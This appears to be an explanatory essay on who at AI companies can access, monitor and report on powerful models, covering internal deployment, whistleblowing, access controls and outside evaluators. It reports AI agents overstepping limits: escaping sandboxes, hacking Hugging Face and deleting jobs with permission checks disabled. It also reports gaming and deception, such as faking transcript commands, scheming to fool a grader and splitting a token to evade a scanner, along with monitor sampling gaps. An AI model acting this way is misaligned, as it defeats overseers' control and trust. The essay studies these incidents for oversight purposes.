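# Staff Access to Powerful AI Systems, Institutional Pressure on Safety Research, and Internal Dissent

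## What staff at an AI company can see, use and report

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Only some of their employees can use models that nobody outside the company has seen, read records of what those models did, and change how the models behave. Management decides who has this access, and what the company's researchers may study, publish and say about their work. These decisions keep dangerous technology away from thieves and competitors, but they also determine who can notice that something has gone wrong and what that person risks by saying so.

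Engineers make an AI model by running a training process that adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, told Axios in *Behind the Curtain* that training a model is closer to growing something than to designing it. Because engineers do not write the model's behaviour line by line, nobody knows in advance everything it can or will do, and the companies employ safety researchers to find out. Some test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Some study alignment, which is how closely a model keeps to the goal people gave it. Interpretability researchers examine the computations inside the model, and others build safeguards: training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, filters on its inputs and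 outputs, and monitors that flag suspicious behaviour.

### Five levels of access to a model

How much these people can find out depends on what they can access. Software testers have long distinguished black-box access (inputs and outputs only), grey-box access (some of the internals) and white-box access (all of them), and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) applied the terms to AI. Their meanings have since shifted. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses "grey-box" for partial access to a model's internals, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs but no internals. To avoid this confusion, this section uses five plainer levels of access.

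Ordinary use means sending requests to the product that customers get, with its safeguards on. An ordinary user can test whether the product refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, while a person with no access has to rely on what the company says. But when the model gives no dangerous help, an ordinary user cannot tell whether it is unable to help or refusing to.

Staff can answer that question, at least in part, by using a model without safeguards. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which they have not trained to refuse, and they can switch off the filters. A researcher who puts the nerve agent request to such a version learns what the model could do for a criminal who got past the protections. The researcher still sees only the answers to their own requests.

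Staff who can read logs and chain of thought can see what models did in other people's sessions and some of the reasons why. Logs record the requests, the replies and the tools a model used. Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes out, which people can monitor. With both, a researcher can investigate whether a model broke a rule by mistake or after recognising the rule. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test at OpenAI and into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Axios reported that investigators read one agent's reasoning, in which it described the attack as "outside intended scope" but continued on the grounds that the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Without that reasoning, it might have looked as if the agents had simply mistaken the target for part of the test. The volume of material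 limits how much people can read themselves. The outside investigators had so much evidence that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

A written chain of thought may also fail to match the computation that produces the answer, and checking for that takes access to the weights or to the internal activity they generate. Researchers also need such access when a model does badly on a test of hacking skill, its written reasoning looks innocent, and they want to know whether it lacks the skill or the test failed to bring it out. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples, and see whether the ability appears. Charnock and colleagues argue that this gives a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do than prompting alone. Permission to alter weights need not include permission to copy them. *Black-Box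 Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes an arrangement in which a person can run any procedure on a model but cannot copy its parameters. Researchers can often do their work this way, without the copy a thief would need.

A full copy of a model's weights does not show how training produced them. That takes knowledge of the model's design, which covers its architecture, its training data, the behaviour that training rewarded and the fixes developers applied along the way. Only someone with those records can say whether training itself taught a model to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's review of a training run that had contributed to the main model in the July incident. The review found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the test systems had become more frequent during the run, and that training had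 then reinforced the habit, which may have contributed to what the model did later. Knowledge of design can also reveal a problem early, including one that could not be worked out from an older model's weights. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico reported in *OpenAI: ricercatori licenziati per aver usato Signal?* that OpenAI researchers had warned in 2026 that the architecture of the company's new Astra models made them harder to monitor.

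The five levels do not always build on one another. An engineer may know a model's design in detail but have no permission to run it without safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues treat access to a model and information about it as separate matters. Still, the order roughly matches the access that different parties usually have. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, the company that owns the model typically has full internal access. A business that deploys someone else's model typically has logs, and a regulator who arrives after an accident has inputs and outputs, plus whatever the owner agrees to hand over. According to a company post reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's own researchers can talk to the engineers responsible and work with source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and versions of models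 saved at different points in training.

### Internal deployment

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. This stage differs from development, when people are still building the system, and from external deployment, when customers or the public can use it. An internally deployed model already does real work, such as writing the company's software or analysing its experiments, often with fewer safeguards than a public product because its users are employees. It may also have permissions that no customer's version has, and Kwon and Casper mention reading the company's private code, changing experimental code and launching training runs.

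The primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argued that AI companies would first use their most advanced future systems internally. For a time, then, staff may be the only people who know that a given system exists. Once a system is public, outsiders can learn about it from customer complaints, academic tests and news reports. They can't observe internal use, so the public relies on what the company decides to disclose.

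As of January 2026, the law only partly closed this gap, according to Kwon and Casper. A proposed US federal act would let regulators demand code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to investigate. California's SB 53 requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but it doesn't require the underlying test data or an independent check on the summaries. By contrast, government inspectors work on site at nuclear plants.

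The main model in the Hugging Face incident was an internal one that OpenAI had not intended to release. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran them with reduced safeguards, in environments that it had tried to isolate from the internet. The agents got out, exchanged messages through shared company infrastructure, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for material that would help with their tasks. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. By OpenAI's account, an internal team had already seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet in late May, but this was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning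 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes from their own tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. The episode led to later disputes, including one over the scope of an outside inquiry, which OpenAI limited to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Another was over the dismissal of three safety researchers in October, which Associated Press covered in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

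### Dissent, whistleblowing and leaking

An employee who sees something alarming can leave, or stay and press for change. The economist Albert O. Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), his book on how people respond to an organisation in decline. Customers exit by switching brands, and members by quitting. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice a chance to work.

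Leaving is a forceful way to object, but the reason for it is hard to infer. *Roger Lowenstein on Albert O. Hirschman and Exit Voice and Loyalty* (Lowenstein, 2025) describes a diner who stops coming to a restaurant, which leaves the owner guessing whether the food was the reason. Lowenstein adds that people who leave can't voice complaints later. That is truer of diners than of employees, because a researcher who resigns can still talk. But the researcher loses access, so they can no longer check a log, and their knowledge becomes more outdated with each model the company trains.

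Dissent is an employee's open disagreement with the employer's decisions, inside or outside the company. Whistleblowing is narrower, and most later scholars use the definition Near and Miceli gave in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), in which a current or former member of an organisation discloses "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control to someone "that may be able to effect action". They add that the whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice and must therefore persuade someone who has it.

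Scholars disagree about whether a report that stays inside the organisation counts as whistleblowing. Near and Miceli include it, partly because nobody had yet shown that internal and external reports work differently. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* uses a separate name for it, and notes that most employees who report something tell a colleague or manager first and don't want bad publicity. Near and Miceli also note that some people have whistleblowing in their job description. Their example is a Defense Department auditor who said that his employer had transferred him against his will after he reported overcharging by a contractor. Safety researchers are in much the same position, because the company pays them to find faults but may still dislike hearing about them.

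Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing excludes ordinary disagreement. An employee who proposes a better way of doing something the company is entitled to do is making a suggestion, however strongly they feel about it. This distinction is hard to apply to AI, because a company may break no law and no promise when it trains a model that its own researchers consider dangerous, and the two sides dispute whether doing so is "illegitimate". If whistleblowing covered only wrongdoing, a warning about a catastrophe caused by lawful conduct would count as a difference of opinion, so in this field the term has to cover danger as well.

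A leak is the release of confidential information, whatever its content or the motive, to people whom the company has not authorised to have it. Giving a journalist the date of a product launch is a leak but not whistleblowing. An employee who reports a containment failure to the company's safety committee is a whistleblower in Near and Miceli's sense, but has not leaked anything. Sending the confidential record of that failure to a newspaper can be both. A rival definition, quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, blurs the distinction by defining whistleblowing as the release of non-public information in moral protest. The distinction affects people's jobs. OpenAI said that the researchers dismissed in October had mishandled sensitive information. One of them denied leaking anything, and another said that talking to the outside investigators had been his job, as The Indian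 Express reported in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026).

Resigning is a form of exit and does not by itself disclose anything. A researcher who resigns and publishes a letter explaining why is also dissenting. The letter is whistleblowing only if it informs someone of a wrong or a danger that they could do something about.

Access also affects whether a person decides to report. Near and Miceli expected people to judge a practice wrong more readily when the evidence is unambiguous, and then to speak up if they think it will do any good. They cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80% of respondents named effectiveness as one of the two factors that mattered most to them, and about 40% named protection from retaliation. These were civil servants' survey answers, and people do not always act as they say they would.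 At an AI company, unambiguous evidence is hard to get without the logs. A model's chain of thought and training records may give an employee a case where one strange answer would only raise a suspicion.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Companies have serious reasons to restrict access to those records. Anyone who copies a powerful model's weights can run it without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to help with a cyberattack, and a malicious employee could do the same. Leaked knowledge can also do damage, because people can use a description of how a filter fails to get past it. A prudent security officer would therefore give deeper access to as few people as possible. But only people with that access can see a reward that teaches cheating or a forbidden plan in a chain of thought, so restricting it also leaves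 fewer people who could report such problems.

The Hugging Face incident supports both tighter access controls and wider sharing of information within the company. OpenAI's response included tighter control over access to model weights, which is reasonable after agents had gained administrator rights on one of its research clusters. But the late May observation had stayed with one team for more than five weeks, and the company did not act on it before the security response of 5 July. OpenAI has not blamed confidentiality for this, and ordinary poor communication would explain it just as well.

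Automated systems may do some of the monitoring, and OpenAI is putting more computing power into them. The company also says it used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so it will probably still need people to recognise new kinds of problems that nobody has told them to look for. If only twenty people may read a model's logs, most of that work falls to them, and none of them can count on anonymity if they report a problem, because management can quickly check all twenty.

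## Limiting which employees may use or examine a model

A company that lets only twenty employees read a model's logs may be worried about theft, about what the model could do while it runs, or about rivals learning how it works. One rule can address all three concerns, and companies don't always say which concern led to the rule. But each concern calls for a different kind of limit, and each limit takes something different away from safety researchers.

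Limits meant to prevent theft or leaks of a model have to stop people from copying its weights, but they can still let researchers use and even fine-tune it. A model can also do harm without being stolen, for example by breaking into a system while doing an ordinary task for an honest employee. Preventing that requires limiting the tools and networks the model can reach and setting how closely someone monitors it. To protect a trade secret such as a model's architecture, a company has to control who learns about it, including people who will never use the model, because employees keep that knowledge when they move to a competitor.

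The reason for limiting access determines when the limit should end. A limit that exists because the model is dangerous to run should end once better safeguards are in place. A limit that protects a trade secret should end when the secret is published. Protection against theft has to last as long as the weights are worth stealing, but the risk of theft is no reason to stop supervised use.

Trade secrets probably cause the most trouble for safety research, because the same fact can be both commercially valuable and alarming. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI began a leak investigation after a September 2026 article about the design of its Astra model. The design reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible, so both competitors and anyone who monitors the model's chain of thought would want to know how it works.

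### How companies limit access

Need-to-know access means that staff get only the systems and information their current task requires. The company usually starts with a list of who may use each system, and its computers then have to verify that the person asking is the one on the list. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers how the company protects its model weights, and a summary on the cybersecurity blog rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists ten controls. They include physical security keys, checks on the device and location of the person asking, and a rule that anyone with privileged cloud access must log in again every hour, which limits how long a thief can use a hijacked session. Permissions also tend to pile up as people change projects. Security engineers call permissions that are always active "standing privileges", and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in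 an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists cutting them among the changes the company made after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

A compartment, meaning a closed project whose details only named staff may share, goes further because it also limits what colleagues may tell one another. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened this kind of secrecy, which it called "information tenting". According to The Decoder's summary of that report, employees could reach only the projects they were specifically cleared for, and people working on the model that became o1, then codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* added that the restrictions applied even between senior staff, and that the system had frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. According to SiliconANGLE's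 *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the Financial Times relied on unnamed people close to OpenAI, so these accounts probably amount to one piece of evidence.

OpenAI reportedly began the crackdown because it suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. Anyone who can get enough answers from the public product can do that, so separating teams inside the company won't prevent it. Tenting is a sensible way to protect the design of a model that rivals can't yet query, but the DeepSeek affair is weak evidence that employees were the problem.

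Lists and compartments also don't stop a person on the list from stealing. To guard against that, Anthropic requires two people to approve access to weights, so an employee acting alone can't get them. It also limits how fast data can leave its network, which helps because weights are large. If a model's weights took up one terabyte and the limit were ten megabits a second (both figures are invented), copying them out would take about nine days, and somebody might notice. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the ten controls work, because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them and, as rud.is points out, did not identify which six.

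Logging gives the company a record to search afterwards and may deter people who know about it, but it doesn't block anything. Anthropic uses AI models to check part of this record. One checks every reply that includes extended reasoning from the most common internal agent tools. Another, which also receives the prompts, checks a quarter of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. After further filtering, researchers review about 50 sessions a week by hand. At the 0.2% rate, if something bad takes a hundred requests, the monitor has roughly an 18% chance of checking at least one of them. According to rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

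When a company suspects a leak, insider-risk investigators use access lists and logs to identify people who could have been the source, then look for contact between them and outsiders. In the Astra case, according to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers the company later dismissed into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their Signal chats. The researchers dispute the company's account.

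### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI restricted its staff's use of a model twice in the summer of 2026, both times citing harm from that use. The first case involved a model that OpenAI had trained to work on its own for very long periods and that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company allowed limited, monitored internal use of the model.

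In one session, the model was instructed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's own instructions called for a submission on the public site GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It first had to get out of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to block outside access, and it found a way after an hour. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another session, a scanner blocked the model after detecting a login token in its code. The model split the token in two, disguised the halves, and rejoined them while the program ran, so that the scanner never processed the whole token. The model's reasoning explicitly stated that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

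OpenAI's existing tests had caught none of this behaviour. The company paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that assesses the whole session rather than each action separately, and can stop the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the misses was a command that would have tried to kill every process the model had permission to kill on that machine, if it hadn't timed out first. OpenAI had restored limited staff access several weeks before it published its account on 20 July, and it reported no serious circumvention since then.

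OpenAI designed and graded the test and decided what counted as severe, and "considerably more" is imprecise. Still, the episode is decent evidence for limiting access. The company found the failures because some people were using the model, and it could stop quickly because the use was limited and monitored.

The attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence that limits on employees keep a company safe, because the agents behind it were running in an evaluation. Rules about which employees may open a session with a model do little about unattended runs. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployment and frontier training runs and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has deactivated one of the unreleased models behind the attack, which is the strictest possible limit on access.

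### The Astra pause

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that ties precautions to a model's abilities. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. Because of this possibility, OpenAI paused all internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

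Because the limit applied to activities rather than people, a researcher whose work already ran in a suitable environment could continue, while a colleague with the same seniority and clearance had to wait. On 18 August a significant number of workloads were still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company restarted the large training run it had paused on 28 August, and that by 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

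I think the most important detail of the pause is that OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. A pause that treats all work alike also stops the experiments that would show whether the model is safe, leaving the company with a dangerous model that it understands less well than it could. OpenAI gave no figures for how much safety work had to wait, or for how long, so outsiders can't tell how far it avoided this problem.

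### Anthropic's Model 2

Anthropic took the opposite position that month. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that the company considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary because of the safeguards in its risk report. One of those models was Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5, the company's strongest released model, "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release.

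In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi reviews what Anthropic disclosed about Model 2. The company called it somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and a noticeable improvement for internal work. On CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

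Before general internal use, Anthropic held a review and tried Model 2 in places where its controls were better. The review was much shorter than the one for a public release. It consisted mostly of discussions among key people, and its evidence came largely from earlier saved versions of the model. thezvi welcomes the review but suggests that the main review may belong before internal use, if that is the most dangerous stage. That seems right for a model that writes much of the company's code, although a long review also delays the evidence that only real use provides, as OpenAI's long-running model showed.

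Wide use by staff also does not guarantee wide examination. An engineer who asks Model 2 to fix a bug will notice if the fix fails, but has little reason to check what else the model did.

### The case for restriction

The argument for keeping access narrow assumes that insiders are a real threat, that giving fewer people access reduces risk, and that this reduction outweighs the scrutiny the company loses.

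The evidence reasonably supports the claim that insiders are a threat, though the public cases described here are less dramatic than the theft of a frontier model. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and said that nobody had accessed any weights. The Free Press Journal also mentions the arrest of a person accused of bugging meeting rooms at OpenAI. Anthropic's current security standard covers criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders, whom the company says no frontier developer can currently stop. If technical controls can't stop a skilled insider, developers have to rely mostly on choosing carefully who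 gets access.

Giving fewer people access generally reduces risk, because there are fewer people to bribe, fewer passwords to steal and fewer chances for careless talk. But counting people misses the AI agents that act on their behalf. rud.is recounts an incident at Anthropic in which an employee, whose AI use the company was not logging, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. An access list would have shown one trusted person, but because of some old instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the incident from the deletion. The company believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

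### What the lost scrutiny costs

The remaining premise, that the lost scrutiny matters less than the risk avoided, is the most open to dispute. A small calculation helps show what it depends on. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year and a 2% chance of spotting a given flaw in the model, and that people act independently. Nobody has measured either figure. The chance that at least one of *n* people leaks is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, and the chance that at least one spots the flaw is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

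| People with access | At least one leaks | At least two leak | Someone spots the flaw, if people are independent | Someone spots the flaw, if they share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% | 33% | 28% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% | 87% | 49% |
| 500 | 39% | 9% | over 99.9% | 50% |

Expanding access from 20 people to 100 raises the risk of a leak by about 7.5 percentage points and the chance of finding the flaw by about 53. If the flaw certainly exists, restricting access to 20 is better only when a leak would do more than seven times as much damage as missing the flaw. If the flaw has only a one-in-ten chance of existing, that threshold drops to 0.7, so restriction can be better even when a leak would do somewhat less damage than missing a real flaw. Under almost any assumptions, the added risk of expanding from 100 people to 500 outweighs the benefit, because the first 100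 will have found most of what there is to find, while the risk of a leak keeps growing.

Shared blind spots make wide access less valuable. The last column shows the results if half of all flaws are of a kind that nobody at the company would recognise, because everyone uses the same tools and has the same idea of what trouble looks like. Each person's chance of spotting a recognisable flaw is set at 4%, which keeps the average across all flaws at 2%. A hundred people then find the flaw 49% of the time, and adding more people cannot raise that above 50%. The extra eighty people add only 21 percentage points to the chance of detection, so a leak needs to be almost three times as damaging as a missed flaw to justify restricting access.

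Who has access to a model can matter more than how many people do. If a hundred people work in ten teams of ten, and everyone on a team notices exactly the same things, they are no more likely to find the flaw than ten people would be, and find it only 18% of the time. Twenty people who each look at the model differently find it 33% of the time, with about a fifth of the leak risk. A company determined to keep its list short could therefore recover much of the lost scrutiny by choosing people from different fields and including some who disagree with management.

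Anthropic's experience suggests that shared blind spots are real. A letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives says that, by Anthropic's own account, the earliest of its models' unauthorised intrusions happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The records already existed, but Anthropic seems to have had no reason to search them for intrusions until then. The letter adds that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Three months without detection can't establish that, but it suggests that adding more people with the same habits would have helped less than the independent figures imply.

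The leak figures are also doubtful because leaks can have a common cause, such as a decision that angers a whole team. In that case, the chance of at least one leak is lower than the table shows, and the chance of several at once is higher. One large accidental test measured a rather different kind of misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons did not run for these contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and only the vendors had vetted them. If 0.1% of them misused that access in a year, there would be about fifty offenders. Anthropic searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. That is mildly reassuring about people with access in general, but it is weak evidence about leaks, because far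 more people have a friend at a rival company to whom they might leak than want a biological weapon.

The calculation's biggest weakness is that it treats all access as the same. Finding a flaw requires logs, a chain of thought or a chance to experiment, while stealing a model requires a copy of the weights. A company can give a hundred people the means to look for flaws and require two approvals for any action involving the weights. If conspirators don't recruit each other, the chance that those hundred people include two thieves is about 0.5%, lower than the 2% risk from twenty people who could each act alone. This doesn't protect trade secrets, which employees can remember and take with them, and logs themselves can contain working attacks or customers' data. Still, the argument for restricting access is strong for the weights and much weaker for the records of what a model did.

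### Exclusive access and the concentration of power

The objection from concentration of power is that the people who keep their access may be more dangerous than the people who lose it, contrary to what the argument has assumed so far. A chief executive who wants to do something illegitimate, such as sabotaging a rival or spying on a regulator, currently needs engineers to do the work, and any of them can refuse, resign or tell others. A capable enough model could do the work instead. If only a handful of people may use that model or read its logs, the colleagues who would have objected never find out, and outsiders may not either if the model is used only internally.

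The objection holds only if a model can replace many skilled staff, and Anthropic says its models can't yet fully substitute for its researchers. Model 2's CoBench score suggests they are getting closer. The company also accepts part of the worry. In a passage that thezvi quotes, it warns that rapid technical progress "could change power structures both within and between nations", although its example is an authoritarian government, not an AI company.

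A person who controls training could also build in a hidden preference that makes the model favour them later. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. thezvi is less sure, because someone could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause something much worse than they intended.

Defenders of restriction can reply that wide access gives more people the chance to abuse a powerful model, and that a thief who obtained it would be accountable to no one. This is a good reason to limit who can run a model without safeguards, but not to limit who can see what those few people did with it. Critics of restriction object mostly to the second limit.

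Another reply is that the same controls apply to executives. Two-party approval prevents a chief executive from taking the weights alone, at least if the second person feels free to refuse. Anthropic also aims for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats, concerning behaviour by humans or AI systems, and training that departs from the public document on how its models should behave. Such a system ought to catch a secret training run by an executive, though its success would depend on who receives the alert and whom that person reports to. The logs would also give management a very good way to find out which employees had been looking into its conduct.

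thezvi judges that Anthropic is not close to reaching that goal. For now, a check on the people at the top has to come from someone who doesn't work for them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, has the authority to request an outside review of the risk report, and it did not request one for the August edition.

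## Outside evaluators with staff-like access

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, eventually published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November 2026. By then, six METR employees had company hardware and office space at Anthropic as embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside a company with access close to that of its staff.

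A customer can test only the product on sale. A contracted tester may see unreleased material, but does a task the company has defined and usually needs its consent to publish. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons for Anthropic and needs approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. An embedded evaluator has more say over which questions to study and can discuss surprising results with the people who know the system.

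Anthropic likened METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The daily work may well be similar, but METR has access because Anthropic granted it. Bank inspectors have legal powers, so they don't need an invitation and the bank can't ask them to leave.

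### What outsiders can't reach

Outside evaluators most obviously lack access to the newest models. *Model access for third-parties*, a post on an AI safety forum, observed that by late June 2026 the most powerful internal models were not available to the public at any price. Its author guessed that public models would trail the best internal ones by three to six months.

The author expected safeguards to be a smaller obstacle, but some commenters had already had trouble with them. One said that cybersecurity safeguards had recently been "a huge issue" for their research on keeping AI under control. Another said that researchers who use a model to speed up their own work mostly need the model itself, while those who study the model also need to fine-tune it and look at its internals. The same commenter warned that a leading company might eventually confine its best model to a small group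 of its own staff, so employees also have a reason to support outside access.

Evaluators don't always say publicly what access they lack. In the same discussion, a commenter who develops evaluation methods at METR guessed that METR would usually complain privately and wait until its published report on a model to raise the issue publicly, but would go to the government if the missing access left a catastrophic risk unresolved. Another commenter thought it would be "clearly very bad" if evaluators had barred themselves from raising the issue in public.

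METR has known about these gaps since its early work on GPT-4, when it was still part of ARC. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement that ARC would have to test the final version of the model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could judge the model's risks reliably. METR described such early tests as informal and called for formal commitments on access. It had more access by early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let it use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

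So an evaluator can study an unreleased model without working on site at the company. Investigating an incident from outside is harder because the evidence is in internal logs. The evaluator also can't tell from the logs alone how the company selected them, and so must be able to ask the staff who did.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August to investigate how the company's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research and under contract to METR.

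OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, in which the investigators would have seen about 285 transcripts, roughly a fifth of the 1,300 or so they eventually reviewed. OpenAI had found those 285 by searching for signs of intrusion, so they could show how agents attacked, but not what share of the agents that could have joined in did so. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, selected by searching for agents that had used the main message board.

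They then checked whether their dataset was still missing anything important. They took 100 random messages from a copy of the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. The method is good, though both sets of records came from OpenAI. The investigators could request data from the company, and they questioned nine of its researchers in some depth. They couldn't search its systems themselves or run the deactivated main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either.

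They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most had started on tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way.

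The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag without breaking into anything. But they believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to fake a proper break-in. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, not to steal answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never turned on a transcript check, and the calculated flag would have passed.

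Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

Such records cannot be fully trusted, because in at least 96 transcripts agents had faked some of their own actions. The transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. Every fake the investigators found was a small test, but they could not rule out better ones they had missed.

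Another weakness was that AI agents did most of the reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues found that these analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious change submitted to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but doubted they would have noticed if it had. The figures for agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of motive, which depend more on the passages an AI chose to show the investigators.

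### Scope and redactions

OpenAI set the dates that the inquiry covered and agreed to seven questions. The inquiry did not cover whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the company's fixes would work. The question of a wider pattern has since become more important because California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and, according to ITPro, called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The inquiry could neither support nor refute that allegation.

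The scope had also caused friction inside OpenAI, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to prevent outside groups from viewing its intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, said he had warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. He was one of the three researchers it dismissed in October. Glaese and Korbak each had a point. The investigators saw enough to reconstruct the attack, but only because OpenAI expanded the data twice, which the original plan did not guarantee.

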